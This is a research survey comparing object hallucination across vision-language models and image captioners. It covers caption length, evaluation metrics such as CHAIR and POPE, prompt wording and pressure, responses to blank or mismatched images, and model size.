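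Feng and colleagues question whether the evidence against long captions is as strong as it looks. They distinguish between making more errors because a caption describes more details and being more likely to get each detail wrong. They accept that earlier text can interfere with later text, but argue that CHAIR overcounts errors in detailed captions.

In one test of the CHAIR metric, researchers had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images and inspected the objects that CHAIR marked as false. CHAIR was wrong about more than 55% of them. Some mistakes came from its literal word matching, which found a bowl in "toilet bowl". Others involved real objects that the human captions left out, such as a laptop's keyboard. Detailed captions contain more descriptive phrases and more minor objects, so both kinds of mistake should get worse with length.

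This is a serious objection to the size of the published scores, but it probably does not overturn the trend. In Han and colleagues' figures, the share counted as false rises from 4.1% in the first sentence to 17.9% in the fourth and later ones. Even if every error in the first sentence were genuine, 77% of those in the later sentences would have to be wrongly counted to remove the rise. The captions that people checked by hand, without CHAIR, show the same trend. Feng and colleagues' examples of missing objects also leave out COCO's object labels, which include keyboards and which CHAIR normally uses too.

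Their own solution, Differentiated Beam Decoding, tries to stop earlier sentences from influencing later ones. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes several short statements about the image in parallel. A scoring rule rewards statements that are probable and that differ from the others.
2. The program selects ten statements, again balancing probability against repetition.
3. The model receives the selected statements with the image and combines them into one caption.

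Feng and colleagues used CLIP to evaluate the captions without CHAIR. Their recall score measures how well CLIP's vectors for the caption's sentences can reproduce its vector for each labelled region of the image. Their precision score does the reverse, and a low value is meant to indicate hallucination. Compared with greedy decoding on 500 images, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's recall from 26.07 to 26.48 and its precision from 28.78 to 28.87. For MiniGPT-4, it raised recall from 26.20 to 27.08 but lowered precision from 26.26 to 26.10.

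These changes are small, and it is hard to tell what they imply about false objects. Feng and colleagues note that CLIP concentrates on the main objects and overlooks details, which is a problem when it is used to measure detail. The results are compatible with their claim that captions can include more detail without becoming less accurate, but do not establish it.

Other methods for reducing hallucination often work partly by shortening captions. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 53% to 36% while making captions 18% shorter, with no improvement in CHAIR_i. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut the average caption from 61 words to 30, and coverage fell from 78% to 70%. Han and colleagues' method shortens captions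 deliberately. After the opening sentence, it cuts the caption off at the first sentence that has too little support from the image, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 21.9% to 10.9%.

A method that barely changes length or coverage provides better evidence. Zheng and colleagues collected objects that a model was likely to invent, partly by prompting it to describe what might lie outside the frame, and made those objects less probable in the caption. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s fell from 52.2% to 41.6% and its CHAIR_i from 14.6% to 11.9%, while average length stayed at about 100 and coverage at about 80%. Some errors in long captions can therefore be avoided without losing detail.

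More detail does not necessarily raise the error rate. For video captions, *EVA-Cap* (2026) rewarded a model during training for covering more events. Coverage rose substantially, while errors per 1,000 tokens went from 8.2 to 8.1. For still images, Zhao and colleagues' method let LLaVA-1.5 write up to 512 tokens with a CHAIR_i of 9.0%, close to the unmodified model's 8.9% at 64 tokens. The longer captions covered 68.3% of the objects, up from 56.6%. Each mention was about as reliable, but there were more of them, so CHAIR_s rose from 24.4% to 34.8%.

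## Dedicated captioners and instruction-following models compared

Li and colleagues, who introduced the POPE questions in 2023, also compared the two families using CHAIR. They had five instruction-following models describe COCO images in response to two requests, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". For the dedicated captioners, they reused scores that Dai and colleagues had published the year before.

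| Model | Request | Average length (words) | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR-Base | none | not given | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| VinVL-Large | none | not given | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| OFA-Large | none | not given | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| BLIP-Large | none | not given | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | short caption | 35.8 | 14.8% | 25.4% |
| LLaVA | short caption | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | short caption | 11.6 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
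| MiniGPT-4 | short caption | 24.7 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| InstructBLIP | short caption | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | brief description | 98.5 | 30.2% | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | brief description | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | brief description | 45.7 | 18.2% | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | brief description | 116.2 | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | brief description | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

LLaVA's brief descriptions included an object absent from the image seven times as often as BLIP-Large's captions did. Li and colleagues concluded that most instruction-following models hallucinate more than the smaller captioners, and suggested that instruction tuning makes the problem worse.

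InstructBLIP was also instruction-tuned, yet fewer than 4% of its captions contained a false object, less than half of BLIP-Large's rate. So instruction tuning does not always cause the problem seen in LLaVA. The models in the table are all from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones do better, but most later comparisons of the two families don't count false objects.

### Caption length

LLaVA wrote 64 words on average when asked for a short caption. BLIP's captions averaged about nine words on 1,000 Flickr photographs in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025).

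CHAIR_s rises with length, so CHAIR_i is the fairer score here. LLaVA's brief descriptions score seven times as high as BLIP-Large's captions on CHAIR_s, but four times as high on CHAIR_i. For LLaVA's short captions, the formula for independent errors gives a rough split between the effects of extra mentions and lower accuracy. LLaVA's two scores fit about 3.6 independent mentions per caption, and at BLIP-Large's error rate that many mentions would produce a CHAIR_s of about 16%. Extra mentions alone would therefore raise the score from BLIP-Large's 8.8% to 16%, and lower accuracy per object would account for the rest of the rise to LLaVA's 32.7%.

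Length probably explains more than that, because object mentions also become less accurate later in a caption. Han and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's first sentences were false, close to BLIP-Large's 4.7%. But LLaVA-1.5 is a later version, so the match may be partly coincidence.

Caption length alone cannot explain the differences in hallucination. MultiModal-GPT's short captions were only about 12 words long, but their CHAIR_i was more than twice BLIP-Large's. MiniGPT-4 wrote longer brief descriptions than mPLUG-Owl, but its CHAIR_i was less than a third of mPLUG-Owl's.

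InstructBLIP's good score depends heavily on length. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave four prompts to a version with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Request to InstructBLIP | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a short caption of the image." | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| "Create a textual summary for the image." | 5.0% | 6.5% |
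| "Create a detailed textual summary for the image." | 25.8% | 59.1% |
| "Provide a detailed description of the image." | 27.0% | 60.9% |

With the same weights, InstructBLIP can score better than BLIP or about as badly as LLaVA, depending on the request. Its share of false mentions rises more than tenfold between the first and last requests, so the extra errors don't come only from naming more objects. InstructBLIP shows that an instruction-tuned model can write accurate short captions, but it becomes less accurate when it writes more.

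InstructBLIP's short captions also leave a lot out. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, tested the same five models on 2,000 COCO images, again asking for short or brief captions. InstructBLIP named an average of 2.2 objects per caption, and 98% of them were real, but it covered only 62% of the objects in the images. LLaVA named 5.0 objects per caption, of which 85% were real, and covered 85% of the objects in the images. By these averages, LLaVA named about two more real objects per caption than InstructBLIP and 0.7 more false ones.

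That estimate is rough because, for objects outside COCO's categories, Datta and Sundararaman decided whether an object was in the image by a vote among four models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The vote was right for 93% of the objects in a sample they checked by hand.

### Training answers written without the image

Li and colleagues offer another explanation for InstructBLIP's score. InstructBLIP was trained on a wide range of public datasets with fairly short answers, while the other models were trained mostly on longer, richer answers written by a text-only language model. The language model had no access to the images, so it could add details they did not support.

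If the language model receives only the human caption "A woman sitting at a table with a laptop" and has to write a full description of the kitchen, it might add that the woman is drinking coffee. If that description becomes a training answer, the loss rewards the vision-language model for predicting "coffee" from a woman, a table and a laptop, even though the picture contains no coffee. Over many such examples, the vision-language model would learn to include plausible additions in its descriptions.

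The mechanism is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The synthetic answers were also longer, so a model trained on them may hallucinate more because it learned to write at length. InstructBLIP's detailed descriptions also suggest that length matters. If clean training answers kept it accurate, its error rate should not have reached 27% when it was asked for detail. A possible counterargument is that a model trained on short answers has had little practice at long ones and falls back on its language prior.

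The models that Li and colleagues group together also vary widely in CHAIR_i on brief descriptions, from 9.2% for MiniGPT-4 to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on answers of the same length, one on answers written by people looking at the images and the other on answers written by a language model working from text. Synthetic answers probably contribute to hallucination, but without such a test the size of their effect is unknown.

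### Practice on COCO

All four dedicated captioners had an advantage in this test because they had been fine-tuned on COCO's training captions, and Dai and colleagues scored them on COCO's test images.

For BLIP, the advantage seems modest. On the NoCaps images that differ most from COCO, BLIP-Large's CHAIR_s was 10.5%, up from 8.8%, and its CHAIR_i was 6.4%, up from 4.7%. Even on these images, a smaller share of its object mentions were false than in LLaVA's short captions of COCO images, though the comparison is rough because NoCaps uses a different list of object categories. Not every captioner did as well, as VinVL-Base's CHAIR_s doubled on the same images.

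The instruction-following models had also trained on COCO images, which Li and colleagues note were the source of most of their instruction data. But these models had less practice writing like COCO's annotators, a skill that improves CHAIR scores. A captioner that has learned which things annotators name, and which words they use, gets credit in doubtful cases such as a coffee table.

CHAIR may also overstate errors more for a model that mentions minor objects. Feng and colleagues judged that more than half of the objects CHAIR marked as false in LLaVA-1.5's captions were not errors. If that held for LLaVA's short captions in the 2023 table, their corrected CHAIR_i would be below 5%, about the same as BLIP-Large's published score. But BLIP-Large's score would presumably fall too after the same inspection, and nobody seems to have inspected both models' captions this way.

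### The text decoder

An instruction-following model has a much larger text decoder than BLIP, trained on much more text. This could give it a stronger language prior and lead it to mention more objects that aren't in the image.

Model size alone does not produce that result. According to Datta and Sundararaman, InstructBLIP and LLaVA came out at opposite ends of the comparison, though both use language models with 13 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored about the same on short captions as the larger version.

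Whether developers train the decoder may matter more. InstructBLIP's and MiniGPT-4's developers froze the language-model decoder and trained only the part that connects it to the image encoder. The developers of the other three models also adjusted the decoder during instruction tuning. The two models with frozen decoders have the lowest CHAIR_i for both requests, but they are also the only two with a larger image encoder, ViT-G/14 instead of ViT-L/14, so either difference could be responsible. A frozen decoder also did not prevent InstructBLIP from hallucinating when it wrote long descriptions.

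Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the training itself more directly in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*. Ordinary instruction tuning computes the loss only on the answer, which a model can often predict from the request without using the image. Their version uses the same training data but also trains the model to predict the request from the image, excluding stock phrases that appear in many requests. They compared the two methods on vision-language models whose language models had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

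To measure how much the answers depended on the image, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the real image with its log-probability given random noise. In a model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the difference was 9% larger after the new training. CHAIR_s fell by 2.2 points and CHAIR_i by 1.7. So the usual loss probably encourages some reliance on the language prior, but changing the loss removed only a small part of the hallucination.

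None of these explanations alone accounts for the results in the table. Caption length has the best support, since changing the prompt moves InstructBLIP from one end of the scale to the other. The evidence on synthetic answers and the decoder comes mostly from models that differ in several ways at once.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would run both families on the same thoroughly labeled images, none of them from COCO or either family's training data, and use the same decoding method for every model. It would compare captions that name the same number of objects, perhaps by scoring only the first few objects in each, and would also report coverage. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers would have to start from a single pretrained model and train one copy on captions, another on short human-written answers and a third on synthetic answers.

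The 2023 table controls for almost none of this. The captioners' scores come from another study and are given without caption lengths, and the instruction-following models differ in encoder, decoder and training data.

A recent model scored about as well as BLIP-Large when its captions were kept short. Wu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-VL-8B at 64 tokens and measured a CHAIR_i of 3.4% and a CHAIR_s of 8%, though its captions were probably still longer than BLIP-Large's. The test had only 100 images, and Qwen3-VL-8B is more than 30 times the size of BLIP's 252-million-parameter version, but the result suggests that the large gap of 2023 came from early instruction-following models and their long captions.

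### Head-to-head tests from 2025 and 2026

Velayuthan and Tavakkoli ran both families on the same photographs. The table below gives their results on undistorted images. Similarity measures how close a model's caption is in meaning to the human captions, using a program that turns sentences into vectors.

| Model | Accepts requests? | Words per caption (Flickr) | CIDEr (Flickr) | Similarity (Flickr) | Similarity (NoCaps) |
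|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 8.7 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 | no | 9.4 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| SmolVLM | yes | 9.9 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| SmolVLM2 | yes | 21.5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PaliGemma | yes | 9.4 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA (Mistral version) | yes | 13.8 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

BLIP-2 joins an image encoder to a large language model, as instruction-following models do, but Velayuthan and Tavakkoli class it as a captioner because it had no instruction tuning. Its similarity scores are almost identical to SmolVLM2's, even though SmolVLM2's captions are more than twice as long. LLaVA has the highest similarity scores on both datasets, but it may be much larger than the other models, since the paper gives its size as both 3 billion and 34 billion parameters.

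CIDEr ranks the models differently. On the Flickr photographs, SmolVLM2's similarity score is within 0.02 of the highest, but its CIDEr score is the lowest of the six, probably because its captions were longer than the human ones. Neither score measures whether the objects in a caption are in the image.

*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Mearns and Cangelosi, 2025) comes closer to holding caption length fixed, limiting every model to 15 tokens. A robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed objects. BLIP-2, with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, described them alongside instruction-following models of 11 billion parameters or more. BLIP-2 called a pair of tweezers "a pair of scissors with a long handle" and a green plastic screwdriver "a green hat". The larger models made similar mistakes. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 described a hexagonal wrench as a jagged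 blade from one angle and a curved pipe from another. Twenty objects are too few to rank the models, but the results show that both kinds of model can hallucinate objects even in short captions.

Bellan, Wittig and Creutzburg (2026), in *Capabilities of Image-to-text Transformation Models*, compared the small instruction-following model Moondream2 with BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Idefics3-8B on 245 scientific figures from conference papers. Moondream2, with about 1.9 billion parameters, had the highest scores for similarity in meaning, though its similarity to the original captions was only 0.39 out of 1. This is unsurprising, since an original caption often explains what a figure is for and does not describe it. Bellan and colleagues class BLIP-2 as instruction-tuned, contrary to Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, so the boundary between dedicated captioners and instruction-following models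 is not settled.

*MONET* (2026), which presents a large image dataset, compares captions by inspection. Florence-2-Large, a small model with built-in captioning modes, wrote the shortest captions, but they were accurate. Two instruction-following models, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL3-8B, wrote more specific captions that covered more of the scene. This fits the trade-off in the older tests, but the comparison uses selected examples and doesn't count errors.

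### When the request changes

A dedicated captioner with fixed settings and greedy decoding produces the same caption for an image every time. An instruction-following model's caption also depends on the request, which developers can adjust to change what the caption omits. *CaptionQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests how useful captions are for answering questions, used four captioning prompts because caption quality is so sensitive to the wording.

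Small differences in a prompt's meaning can have large effects. In the 2023 table, a "short caption" and a "brief description" are nearly the same request, but LLaVA's CHAIR_s almost doubled from one to the other, while InstructBLIP's hardly changed. The prompt seems to affect the kind of false object less than the number. Datta and Sundararaman gave three models 14 versions of a request for a short description, and on average the false objects were about as close in meaning to the real objects as they had been with the original two requests.

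Warnings in the prompt help a little. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a set of prompts meant to discourage hallucination and added one at random to each request to InstructBLIP. CHAIR_s fell from 59.1% to 45.1% and CHAIR_i from 25.8% to 20.9%. Coverage also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%, so part of the improvement came from saying less.

A prompt can also lead a model to name more things rather than fewer. The photo-management program PhotoPrism uses small models to label pictures, and its *Vision Model Comparison* (2026) tested prompts that state how many labels to give. Models returned 1.9 to 3.5 times as many labels with these prompts. Qwen3-VL-4B went from 3.0 labels per image to 10.3, and the share of images where it named both the main subject and the setting rose from 75% to 97%, so it could evidently identify more than it had been reporting. The test used only 16 images and did not count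 wrong labels, and PhotoPrism warns that a model can raise this kind of score by guessing.

PhotoPrism's caption results also suggest that newer models are better at keeping to a short format. Its seven locally run models wrote captions of 9 to 18 words, compared with LLaVA's 64.

Where the request appears can also matter. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) reports an experiment that put the request inside the image instead of supplying it as text. On 500 COCO images, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_s from 32.3% to 24.7%. The same change made InstructBLIP and LLaVA perform worse.

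### Insistent requests

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure makes models invent more. They generated 600 images that each lacked one important detail, such as legible writing on a name badge or a readable time on a clock, so any specific answer about that detail was a hallucination. They put five increasingly forceful requests to MiniCPM-V 2.6-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

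| Level | Request about an illegible name badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Is the name clearly visible in this image?" (yes or no) |
| 2 | "Please attempt to transcribe the name" |
| 3 | "Accurately transcribe the name" |
| 4 | "You are required to provide the transcription" |
| 5 | "You will immediately provide the name", with refusal forbidden |

People then judged whether each response made something up. For all three models, the hallucination rate rose sharply from level 1 to level 2, but it did not rise steadily with more force after that. It fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V.

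In the sample responses, a model asked about the badge answered at level 1 that the name was not visible. It gave the name as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at level 3 and "NATURAL" at level 4, then refused to answer at level 5, citing privacy. Shown an unreadable clock, a model gave the time as about 10:10 and added that watch advertisements often use this time. That answer seems to come from the language prior rather than the image. At level 5 the model changed the time to 9:07.

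Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording can trigger the models' safety training and make them refuse. They did not test this, and the drops come at a different level for each model, in two cases before the wording becomes hostile. The rise from level 1 to level 2 is also hard to attribute to tone, because the task changes too. Level 1 prompts ask whether a detail is visible, while level 2 prompts assume there is something to transcribe. At least some level 5 clock prompts ask for the "name" on the clock instead of the time, which could have confused the models.

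A model that can correctly identify a name as unreadable may still make one up when the prompt assumes it is readable. "Is there any readable text?" is therefore a better first prompt for a captioner than "Read the text".

### Blank and mismatched images

An instruction-following model can also decline, by replying that the image is blank or does not show what the user asked about. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this. The researchers tested 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, each with four different images: the right one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. They call it a mirage when a model answers as if an unsuitable image supported the question.

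The mirage rate across the three unsuitable inputs ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. Newer versions were not always better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on Qwen2-VL-7B (69.9%), but InternVL3.5-8B (76.0%) did worse than InternVL3-8B (70.7%). Larger models in the same family declined to answer more often.

| Qwen2.5-VL version | Mirage rate |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.0% |
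| 32 billion | 38.6% |
| 72 billion | 28.1% |

More than a quarter of the largest model's responses were still mirages. Another AI model judged the responses, and it probably overcounted mirages for every model. It missed very few real ones, but people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 73.9% of black images, compared with 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of wrong images from another field. Asked where the colon was most prominent in a black image, it answered the upper right. A wrong image contains something that conflicts with the question, which may be why it prompts more refusals than a black one.

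Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training loss. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 90% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and 10% are green, and the image always shows which colour is correct. For the question "What colour is the banana?", ignoring the image raises the average loss by only 0.33, using natural logarithms. If ten colours were equally common, it would raise the loss by 2.3. When the question alone largely predicts the answer, the training loss therefore differs little between a model that uses the image and one that guesses from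 the question.

Ordinary training also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never affects how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model answers as if it had been given the sort of image that usually accompanies the question.

In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions that always came with the right image raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Fine-tuning on a mixture that also included blank and wrong images, where the correct answer was to refuse, brought the rate down to 6.1%. But the model then declined to answer 22.2% of questions about the right image, up from 1.6%. Fine-tuning only on the right images also raised accuracy on valid images, so a developer who does this with a small model could remove most of its ability to decline and not notice.

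Prompting has a similar trade-off. Instructing the original model to answer directly doubled its mirage rate to 89.9%. Instructing it to abstain when the image did not support the question reduced the rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid questions.

These figures are for questions and may not carry over to the prompt "Describe this image." A question about the colon suggests something for the model to hallucinate, which a plain request for a description does not.

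A dedicated captioner gets no hint either. In its case the formula above has no *Q*, so a captioner that ignored the image would lose all the information the image carries about the caption. Captions for different photographs have little in common, so this loss would be large, and training strongly favors using the image. But a captioner has no request to refuse, and it doesn't learn to caption blank or unreadable images unless its training data includes captions for them. Given a black rectangle, it still produces the caption its decoder rates most probable, just as NVDA's captioner described a computer desktop as an advertisement for a fashion show.

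## What changes when the model is small

In tests by Mañas and colleagues, SmolVLM2, with 2.2 billion parameters, named an object that wasn't in the image in fewer than half as many COCO captions as LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two models also differ in age, training data, image encoder and language model, any of which could matter more than size, so the result doesn't show that having fewer parameters makes a model more accurate.

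Training data alone can make a large difference. Huang and colleagues built the two smaller ArgusVLM models from the same encoder and language models as the SmolVLM models of the same sizes, but trained them on different data, including 591,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. The table shows accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, and CIDEr scores for COCO captions.

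| Parameters | SmolVLM: POPE | ArgusVLM: POPE | SmolVLM: CIDEr | ArgusVLM: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | 80.1% | 87.3% | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| 500 million | 85.9% | 86.3% | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| About 2 billion | 87.7% | 89.3% | 0.89 | 1.42 |

SmolVLM's accuracy rises with size, mostly between the two smallest models. But new training data raised the 256-million-parameter model's accuracy by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 7.6-point gap between the smallest and largest SmolVLM. With that data, it even did slightly better than the 500-million-parameter ArgusVLM. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with COCO images, since both the new training data and POPE's usual test images come from COCO.

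CIDEr rewards captions written like COCO's, so it is a poor measure of what these models can see. Qwen3-VL-2B scored only 0.22 on CIDEr but answered 89.4% of the POPE questions correctly, so the smallest SmolVLM's score of 0.12 in the same CIDEr test does not by itself show that it sees poorly.

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, because the makers usually train every size on similar data and often keep much the same encoder. Marafioti and colleagues give the encoder sizes for SmolVLM, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives them for Qwen3-VL. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, and *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers the other two families.

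| Family | Model sizes | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 256 and 500 million | 93 million parameters |
| SmolVLM | 2.2 billion | 400 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 and 7 billion | same design in both |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 and 4 billion | 300 million |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 billion | 400 million |
| InternVL3.5 | 1 to 14 billion | 300 million |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12 and 27 billion | 417 million, identical weights |

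A larger model in one of these families is therefore mostly a larger language model. Only Gemma 3 uses exactly the same encoder at every size, because its developers froze it. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the encoder is trained further alongside the language model, so its weights can differ between sizes.

### Qwen2.5-VL at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of captions. They tested both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 500 COCO images with a limit of 128 tokens and found that the smaller model hallucinated less.

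| | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_i | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| CHAIR_s | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| POPE accuracy | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| POPE F1 | 86.9% | 84.7% |

The gap in CHAIR_s is 19 captions out of 500, which could be chance. If both models described the same images, as they presumably did, the gap would pass the usual test of significance only if at most 93 images had a false object in only one of the two captions. The safest conclusion is that the 3-billion-parameter model did not do worse.

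The smaller model may have scored lower because it said less. Hu and colleagues don't report caption length or coverage for these two models, but the formula for independent errors gives a rough estimate of mentions per caption: about 3.6 for the smaller model, with a CHAIR_i of 7.2% and a CHAIR_s of 23.6%, and about 3.5 for the larger one. Real captions contain more mentions than that, because errors cluster in some images, but the similarity suggests that the smaller model didn't get its lower score by naming fewer things. The token limit may also have cut many captions from both models to about the same length. The smaller model could still have kept to easier objects, which we can't check without coverage data.

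The POPE scores show a much bigger difference between the two models than their accuracy suggests. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. Because half of the objects in POPE are present, recall can be worked out from accuracy *A* and F1:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{1-F_1}$$

By this formula, the smaller model answered "yes" for about 96% of the objects that were present and about 25% of those that were absent. For the larger model, the figures were about 77% and 5%. The two models' accuracy is nearly equal because the smaller model's extra false objects are about as numerous as the larger model's extra omissions.

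When asked about objects that aren't in the image, the smaller model says "yes" far more often, but it doesn't name more absent objects in its own captions. Its tendency to say "yes" may depend on the test, since Huang and colleagues measured 88.1% accuracy for the same 3-billion-parameter model.

### Pictures that contradict common sense

If small models rely more on what is usual, they should do especially badly when a picture shows something unusual. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows something that contradicts common sense, such as a hand with six fingers, a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. The other shows the normal version of the same scene. The model sees one image at a time and answers a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question about it.

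Counterfactual accuracy is the share of questions about the odd images that the model answers correctly, where the correct answer is what the image shows. Common-sense accuracy is the same share for the normal images. The table averages accuracy over the two question formats. The Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL answer directly, while the Thinking versions write out their reasoning first.

| Parameters | Instruct: odd images | Instruct: normal images | Thinking: odd images | Thinking: normal images |
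|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36.2% | 80.8% | 53.2% | 92.2% |
| 4 billion | 43.2% | 90.5% | 51.2% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 43.5% | 93.7% | 51.5% | 94.5% |
| 32 billion | 50.8% | 93.0% | 58.4% | 94.2% |

Larger Instruct models do better on the odd images, but the model with 8 billion parameters gets only two more answers right out of 600 than the one with 4 billion. The smallest model does no better on these images than random guessing, which would score 37.5%.

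That model also has more trouble with normal images. The gap between normal and odd images is 45 points at 2 billion parameters, 47 at 4 billion, 50 at 8 billion and 42 at 32 billion. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter model defaults to common sense as much as the smallest. When the Instruct models answered a multiple-choice question about an odd image incorrectly, they picked the common-sense answer in 74% (the smallest model) to 85% of cases, though two other wrong answers were available.

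The Thinking results are less regular. Accuracy on odd images falls slightly from 2 to 4 billion parameters, barely moves at 8 billion and then rises by about 7 points. The Thinking version beats the Instruct version at every size, and the 2-billion-parameter Thinking model beats even the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. But written reasoning doesn't always help the model perceive an image accurately. When shown a hand with six fingers, the smallest Thinking model went through the fingers, counted five on each hand and gave the normal answer.

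The yes-or-no half of the test has a flaw. In the published examples, the question puts the normal state first, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The right answer for the odd image is then "no", so a model that tends to answer "yes" loses points whether or not it expects chickens to have two wings. Yes-or-no accuracy for the Instruct models rises and falls, from 40% to 52%, 45% and 56%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and scores on them rise at each step, from 32% to 34%, 42% and 46%.

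*ReactBench* found a similar pattern with edited photographs. In all four model families that allow a comparison, the larger model did better on questions about an object that had been deleted from the photograph, such as the wheels of a skateboard.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller: accuracy | Larger: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 72 billion | 47.0% | 55.6% |
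| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 32 billion | 50.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 27 billion | 43.2% | 48.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 26 billion | 38.6% | 48.3% |

A larger model doesn't always do better than a smaller one from another family. Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters beats Qwen3.5 with 27 billion. A smaller model can also do better than a larger one from the same family. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters and 47.2% with 72 billion.

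All of these tests use leading questions about images chosen to mislead. They are good evidence that small models are more easily led into errors, but they provide little evidence of how often small models make errors without leading questions when describing an ordinary scene, such as a kitchen.

### Does a 500-million-parameter model fail differently?

In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Mehmet Kaan Erol compared the number and kinds of errors made by SmolVLM2-500M and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model captioned 2,000 COCO images and answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. To save memory, Erol compressed Qwen's weights to 4 bits each but kept SmolVLM2's at 16. The models therefore differed in precision and architecture as well as size, and Erol attributes the differences in results to this pair of models rather than to any one factor.

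Qwen answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, against 47.8% for the smaller model. The smaller model scored slightly higher on captions, 92.2% to 91.0%, but this means almost nothing because the test was so loose. A caption passed if it shared one content word of at least three letters with the human caption, so "A woman riding a horse" would pass for the kitchen photograph.

GPT-4o then sorted 100 failures per model from each dataset. The percentages below leave out spatial errors and those that fitted no category.

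| Kind of error | SmolVLM2: captions | Qwen: captions | SmolVLM2: questions | Qwen: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness (misses a prominent object) | 46.6% | 17.2% | 26.4% | 27.8% |
| Semantic drift (right object, wrong facts) | 53.4% | 82.8% | 69.4% | 51.9% |
| Prior bias (plausible guess from the type of scene) | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 20.4% |

Erol suggests that the compact model more often omits key objects from captions, while the larger one identifies them but describes them wrongly. If so, object fixation would be worse in smaller models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak because GPT-4o sorted only the 8% or 9% of captions that had failed the one-word test, and these are not typical.

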